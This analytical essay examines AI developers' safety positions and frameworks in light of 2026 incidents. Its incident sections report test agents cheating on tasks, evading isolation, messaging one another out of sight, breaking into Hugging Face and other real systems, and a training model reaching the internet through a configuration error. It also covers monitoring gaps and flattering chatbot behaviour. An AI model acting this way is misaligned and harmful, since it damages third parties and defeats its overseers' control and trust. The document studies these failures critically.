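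The companies' leaders also took different public positions. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever others did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

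These positions are a poor guide to what the companies do. Musk sided with Amodei, yet the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Musk's company, xAI. Zuckerberg doubted the need for a common slowdown but had delayed a release. Some Meta employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so his view may not represent that of the company's researchers.

Companies also differ over openness. Anthropic did not sign a 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that the company published its own position three days later. Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with more powerful models than America's. He denied ever advocating a ban, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of another company's model. Distillation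 could spread dangerous capabilities, and it could also draw customers away from Anthropic. A company that gives its models away has less reason to consider distillation a danger.

### What developers have in common

Despite these differences, developers face the same situation, whoever runs them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The invented figures below show how much one company values each outcome.

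| | The rival slows down | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| The company does not | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by carrying on at full speed, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could each have had 3. If an inspector could detect whoever broke an agreement and impose a penalty of more than one point, slowing down would become the better choice for both. The incentive to carry on would explain why leaders who say they favour restraint rarely slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all support the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The institute also judges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier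 pledges to pause unilaterally.

The argument assumes that every company ranks the outcomes in this order. A company that expects little harm from full speed may prefer a race to a joint slowdown, in which case it faces no dilemma. Zuckerberg's remarks could reflect such a view or his company's wish to catch up.

Staff take their ideas with them when they move between developers. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to run OpenAI's Preparedness team and then, according to TNW, moved to work on self-improving AI. Developers also meet in the Frontier Model Forum, and their frameworks are similar in form. When a concept has passed through several companies in this way, it may be more accurate to credit a group of people than any one employer.

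### When "developers" is a fair subject

A writer can fairly make "developers" the subject of a sentence when it describes a situation they share, such as "developers lose customers if they slow down alone", or conduct the writer has checked company by company, such as "none of the nine developers scored above D+ for existential safety". If even one major developer is an exception, the sentence should give a number or names. "Developers dropped persuasion" is misleading because OpenAI dropped that category, but Google DeepMind added a similar one five months later.

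The company is the right subject for a sentence about an official act. OpenAI published a framework, whoever drafted it, and is answerable for its contents. A team should be named separately when its aims differed from its employer's, as the Superalignment team's did when it was short of computing power.

Claims about motives and beliefs need the most care. "Anthropic believes" should usually become "Amodei wrote" or "version 3.0 of the policy states", because the company's staff may hold different beliefs. Critics of the industry's power could object that naming so many people and documents makes a common pattern harder to see. A writer can answer most of this objection by stating how many companies fit the pattern and naming those that don't. A claim that a company chose a category to protect its sales needs evidence of who wanted the change, who had the authority to make it and what they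 said at the time.

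## What the incidents of 2026 say about the categories

Incidents are a useful test of risk categories because a company can write a category to suit the tests it already runs, but has much less control over what goes wrong. A category that matches a real risk should help people expect such incidents, or at least describe them afterwards. Describing them is easier, since a heading as broad as "loss of control" would fit many accidents. Using a category to put a safeguard in the right place beforehand is harder.

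### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, each with its own task, and OpenAI had meant most of them to work in isolation and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round these controls, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

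About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. Broken tasks, a common fault in benchmarks, helped to cause the harm in this case.

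OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation after all, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so these incidents might never have become public without the review.

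The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Google and Meta have since described models that took unplanned or forbidden steps during tests, so far without significant consequences, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. The hazard is therefore not limited to one company. Shared habits may still contribute to it, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

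### Whether the lists had named the hazard

By May 2026, OpenAI's two frameworks between them covered cyberattacks, long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and loss of control. These categories could describe most of what happened in the July break-in.

Fortune (2026) reports that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The models behind the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet that condition. Whether a safeguard was compulsory depended on how a research category was defined, and OpenAI decided whether a model met the definition.

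The lists were less useful on coordination between agents. Delaney and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that companies would neglect this subject. METR found that in July 2026 the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI is now building training tasks to teach its models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them.

None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 had a heading for harm caused by testing. Developers treat a test as a way to learn about a danger, and they turn off safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff used, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not run the monitors on the July tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day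 before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Some outsiders had come closer to naming this hazard. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues warned that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and wanted auditors to examine how companies use models internally. The online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. Tests seem to have attracted less concern because their targets were supposed to be fictional. After its review, Anthropic wrote that such a test may look low-risk, but that a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment with no sensitive information.

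### How organisations come to accept warning signs

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched a space shuttle in January 1986 although engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. She found that people had mostly followed the rules. The design assumed that such damage would not occur. When it did, engineers investigated, judged the damage to be within a safety margin and classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When they found further damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design.

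Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Tight schedules encouraged it, and so did dividing information between NASA and its contractors, which left few people able to see the whole pattern.

OpenAI's account of the months before the break-in is similar in some ways. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and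 failed to act on them.

This fits Vaughan's point about divided information better than it fits normalisation. Showing normalisation would require evidence that staff had reviewed the agents' behaviour and decided it was acceptable, and OpenAI's published summary contains none. Researchers at OpenAI did tell METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, but they may have learned this only from the later investigation.

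The label "security incident" may also have affected the response by focusing attention on the software faults, which staff repaired, rather than on why the models were exploiting them. One would expect this sort of response if existing categories guide how staff handle unfamiliar events.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), published in July, the month of the break-in, applies Vaughan's work and other studies of disasters to AI. It argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its people and organisations, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Good benchmark results therefore do not establish that a model's use is safe. One of the paper's examples is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but the subsystem differed in important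 ways in the airliner, and fatal crashes followed. The paper recommends senior safety posts, incentives for habitual critics, records that make decisions traceable, and critical reviews after near misses.

The July incident supports much of this argument. The break-in came from a combination of impossible tasks, a shared software service, missing monitors and a very persistent model. Testing the model alone would not have covered the other three. The paper is less convincing where it rejects questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. A better-organised company might have caught this earlier, but its model would still have had these tendencies. Alignment researchers study such tendencies, though the paper describes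 their work as too focused on components.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic changed its diagnosis within about a month. On 30 July it called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified an operational security failure but also two alignment problems, which were that the models had rationalised their actions and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, says the company also wrote to Congress that the cases were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, and later retreated from that position.

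Anthropic had new evidence by the end of August, though critics may suspect that it first chose the diagnosis that reflected better on its product. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection could not explain its behaviour. The choice of diagnosis matters because a company can repair a misconfigured test without changing the model, while an alignment problem calls for more training.

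OpenAI paused some training in August and introduced new conditions for resuming work. It now monitors every test and training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. These conditions depend on a model's general capability and its access to tools, not on the kind of harm it might cause.

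In September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's framework specifically covers this behaviour, so the company held back a product over a hazard for which it had no threshold.

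Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. By November it had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and planned to move more than 100 others. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have added a category for harm that arises from testing, although OpenAI has promised to extend its framework. Taking training offline probably does more to prevent a repeat than a new category would. But outsiders would learn from a published category what the company has undertaken to watch for, and they would notice if the company later removed it.

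### Who wrote the record

Most of what is publicly known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI did invite METR, which sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to the company's offices for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and it could redact non-public information. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but the account of how managers handled the warning signs comes largely from OpenAI.

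METR is unusually frank about the limits of its report. Its investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this influenced their judgement when editing and redacting it, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

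Hugging Face, which had no reason to protect OpenAI, published its own analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The Decoder reports that their goal was to steal test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The victim and the outside investigators broadly agree about what happened, and OpenAI has published facts that embarrass it. The main gap in the record is what managers knew in May and June, and internal messages from the time would be the best evidence.

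### Harms to users

Emotional dependence on a chatbot and self-harm after conversations with one do not fit easily into companies' lists of severe risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover both, but companies mostly leave them to policies other than their frontier safety frameworks.

OpenAI had an early warning of this kind of harm in April 2025. Ten days after publishing the framework that dropped persuasion, it released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering and prone to endorsing users' doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it went ahead with the release because its usual tests and feedback from a user trial looked good, and it had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy.

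In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since many would have been in distress anyway and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot.

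OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before release, which suggests that a company may address some harms missing from its main framework. But the framework still had no threshold for emotional reliance that would oblige OpenAI to hold back a model.

Legal definitions of catastrophe also tend to exclude such harms. California's casualty threshold applies to a single incident, so 5,000 separate suicides would not meet it, however much a chatbot had contributed to them. One justification is that courts and regulators can respond to individual deaths before the total becomes large, and bereaved families have already sued OpenAI. That justification depends on somebody collecting the cases and looking for a common cause, which is difficult while companies hold most of the conversations.

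### Novices in the laboratory

Nearly every framework lists biological weapons, but there is no well-documented attack in which a language model was decisive. The best direct evidence on whether models help novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025.

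| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The group with language models also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

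So few people completed the sequence that the main result is imprecise. If p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂].

This range runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example (here, a rise from 6.6% to 33%). It can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate or made no difference.

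The trial also provides little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, or about skilled and well-funded groups. Like other uplift studies, it had to use harmless substitute tasks. It does give some reason to doubt that answers to written biology questions predict well what a novice can do in a laboratory.

None of this shows that companies were wrong to list biological weapons. They list them because an attack could be catastrophic even if it is unlikely, and a threshold is meant to prompt safeguards before anyone is hurt. Those safeguards could also explain a year without attacks. Better evidence would come from repeating the trial with newer models and more people, and from stating beforehand what result would justify relaxing the safeguards.

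### Vindication and blind spots

People who had warned for years that AI systems might evade human control can claim that the events of July 2026 proved them right. Critics had often called such warnings self-serving when they came from AI companies. The dangers were largely hypothetical when ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for them before its release in 2023. Three years later, agents collected credentials, got round controls and attacked another company, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did one of METR's investigators, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

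The incident supports the warning about control more than the fear of human extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and the damage was limited. It does not show why companies had issued such warnings, since a warning can be both profitable and correct. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", a phrase that may also serve its interests, because it makes a failure of the company's own safeguards sound partly like a problem for everybody.

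Critics of the lists can cite the same events. The frameworks focused on what a model could do and whether to release it, but the July harm came from an unreleased model in one of the company's own tests. Developers overlooked a hazard in their own routine work, which is some evidence for the selection claim.

Commercial interest does not explain the oversight well, however. A break-in during a test is expensive and embarrassing, so even a company that cared only about profit would have wanted to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, also had a model act without authorisation during one of its tests. People who test models for a living, whoever employs them, may have been used to thinking of the test as the safe part of the work.
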